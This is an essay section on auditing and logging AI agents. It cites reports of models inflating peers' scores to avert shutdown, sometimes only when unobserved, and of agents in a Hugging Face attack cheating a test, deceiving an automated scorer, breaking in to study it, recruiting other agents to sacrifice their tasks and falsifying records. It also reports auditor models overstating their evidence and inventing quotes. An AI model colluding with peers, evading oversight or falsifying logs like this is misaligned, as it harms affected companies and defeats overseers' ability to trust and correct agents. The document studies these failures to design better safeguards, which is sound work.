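The most worrying result for an audit is Fortune's (2026) report that models raised the scores of weak peers to keep them above the shutdown threshold. In some cases, a model changed the scores only when it thought people were not watching.

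The researchers are unsure why this happens. The models may be copying the way people protect each other in the texts they learned from, or they may be generally averse to harming other agents (Fortune, 2026). The experiments used invented scenarios in which another model's survival was at stake, and newer models have since been released. The experiments show that favouritism is possible, but they don't measure how common it would be in an audit of invoices.

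The Hugging Face investigators faced this problem in practice. They had six days at OpenAI's offices to review about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them extremely long. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had carried out the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis, but they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

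An auditor can be too lenient without favouring anyone. Dai and colleagues had three models answer questions about agents' records, quote the passages that supported their answers, and indicate whether each passage was more than the agent's account of itself. A program then checked the quotes.

| Model | Quotes that were more than the agent's own words | Quotes the model said were | Quotes that didn't exist |
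|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 69% | 87% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 96% | 7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 94% | 15% |

All three models thought their evidence was more independent than it was. The remedy is to leave as little as possible to the auditor's judgement. A program can compare lists of payments, check that every quote exists and label who wrote it. For the decisions that remain, the companies can do three things:

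- Hide from the auditor which agent it is judging and what will happen if the agent fails.
- Mix in cases with known faults, to see whether the auditor reports them.
- Have people check a random sample of the cases that the auditor cleared.

The first two measures work only if the auditor can't guess what they conceal. A model that grades honestly only when it thinks people are watching would pass the test cases if it recognised them. Using a different model from the one under audit also helps, though different models share many mistakes.

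### Harm that comes before detection

Harm can continue if nobody reads the log, even when it is complete, accurate and easy to search. The dates in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) show how long this can last.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11 to 13 | The attack reaches its peak |
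| 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 | One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raises an alert |
| 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |

OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and messages, and the investigators later used them to reconstruct most of the attack. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

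Delaying agents' irreversible actions and capping what they can spend in the meantime both reduce the damage. But a delay helps only if some check can recognise the problem before the delay ends. If C's payment follows every rule, the witnesses will countersign the checkpoint and the gateway will release the money half a second later.

### Whether logging deters an agent

A log might prevent harm by making an agent expect to be caught. For a person or a company, this depends on how likely detection is and how large the penalty is. Suppose C can steal 900 and must return it, plus a fine, if someone finds out. If *p* is the probability of detection, the theft stops being profitable when:

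`fine > 900 × (1 − p) / p`

| Chance of detection | Fine needed, on top of returning the 900 |
|---|---|
| 90% | More than 100 |
| 50% | More than 900 |
| 10% | More than 8,100 |

Better logs therefore allow smaller fines. The calculation assumes that whoever pays the fine also decides whether to steal, and minds losing the money.

An AI agent may not fit either assumption. It usually owns nothing. If the companies shut down one copy of C, another copy with the same aims can continue its work. If C cares about an outcome in the world and not about its own survival, being shut down is a loss to C only if it makes that outcome less likely. An agent that was about to finish its task loses almost nothing by being shut down.

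Some of the Hugging Face agents looked for others that had little of their computing budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the group useful information. Several of the recruited agents crashed or ended their own runs as a result. Threatening to fail these agents individually would have had little effect.

The agents did care about one kind of audit. They had quickly found a way to produce the right answer to any task in the test without solving it, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. METR and Redwood Research, the organisations behind the investigation, told Forlini that the agents then spent nearly all their effort on convincing the scorer that they had found the answers legitimately. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

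The belief was also wrong. OpenAI's scorer did not read the transcripts, so the agents could have just submitted their answers. Expecting an audit seems to have led them to attack another company when they would otherwise only have cheated on the test.

At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators studied showed clear interest in altering their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified actions, although every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. Only a second writer could reliably expose subtler cases.

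When the agents explained in writing why they wanted to alter the records, they always mentioned the automated scorer and never the people who might investigate later. They may not have cared whether people found out, or may not have thought about it.

Logs may still deter agents. These agents thought they might be able to change the record, and they might have behaved differently if they had known they couldn't. Even so, this evidence means that a company shouldn't rely on deterrence when it decides what an agent may do.

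### Making the operator answerable

A penalty makes more sense for the company that runs the agent. The company has money and a name that it can't easily change, and it decides which model to use, what the agent can access and who reads the log. If B's company has to pay for whatever B does, it has a reason to give B a lower spending limit and to investigate alarms the same day. This works even if B is indifferent to punishment, because the possibility of a penalty influences people at the company before B acts.

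It also means the companies only have to establish that C made the second payment without permission, not why C paid twice, which is the hardest question in the audit.

A company that pays for every proven fault has a reason to keep poor records, so the contract should count a missing record against the company that was supposed to keep it. A small company might also run agents that can do more damage than it could pay for, so it would need insurance or a deposit.

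A harder objection is that B's company may not be at fault. If it rents the model from a developer, it can't inspect or change the model's aims. B's company could compensate A and then claim the money back from the developer if the model was defective. That claim would be hard to prove, because the log records what B did but not why. But A would already have its money, and the dispute over the cause would be between the two companies that know most about B.

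Operator liability does little about harm that money can't repair, or about a company that wants its agent to cheat and expects to get away with it.

### Why large conspiracies are still easier to catch

Logging can be worthwhile even if it doesn't deter misaligned agents, because a large conspiracy needs a lot of communication and a sound log makes it hard to remove traces of it afterwards.

Working in a large group also made the Hugging Face agents more capable. According to Wijk and colleagues, the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done alone. Logging that forced misaligned agents to work alone or in very small groups would limit what they could do, even if nobody caught them.

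The surviving evidence supports this view. The investigators had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Some agents tried to edit or delete messages, but the investigators saw none succeed, even though OpenAI hadn't designed the board as an audit log.

A random audit is more likely to catch agents that exchange more messages. Suppose an auditor reads a random one in every 1,000 messages and always recognises a suspicious one. The auditor has a 2% chance of catching two agents that exchange 20 messages. The Hugging Face agents sent 1,188 messages in the first three hours of their main message board, not counting files, and 1,953 in the first six. The same auditor would have had a 70% chance of noticing them within three hours and an 86% chance within six, more than two days before the attack reached its peak.

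A sound log exposes misconduct only if someone is reading the right record. The agents used a service that nobody was checking for messages, and the evidence went unnoticed there for more than a week.

A company also can't count on one of the agents to report a plot. If 700 people each had an independent 1% chance of reporting one, there would be a less than 0.1% chance that nobody did. But about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, so their decisions were far from independent. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in.

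Traceability limits conspiracies that last longer than the time between two readings of the log, but it does much less against two agents that need only a few messages to conspire.

| Threat | Status | What the best answer achieves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Both parties omit or invent an action | Narrowed | Outside counts expose it if money or goods should have moved |
| 2. Influence travels outside the record | Narrowed | Isolation and wider recording close the channels that the companies know about |
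| 3. Permitted messages have a second meaning | Open | The log proves the words but not what the recipient understood |
| 4. The stated reason is false | Open | Repeated runs can cast doubt on a reason, but models need to write down less and less of their reasoning |
| 5. A signed entry about the physical world is untrue | Narrowed | Random inspections catch repeated lies if the inspector is honest |
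| 6. Permitted steps add up to harm | Narrowed | Limits on totals stop the harms that someone foresaw |
| 7. Agents favour other agents | Closed for witnesses that use an ordinary program, narrowed for auditors | Programs, hidden test cases and human checks leave less room for favouritism |
| 8. Harm comes before detection, or the agent doesn't care | Narrowed for actions that must pass a gateway, open for the rest | Delays and spending caps limit the damage, and operator liability gives people a reason to use them |
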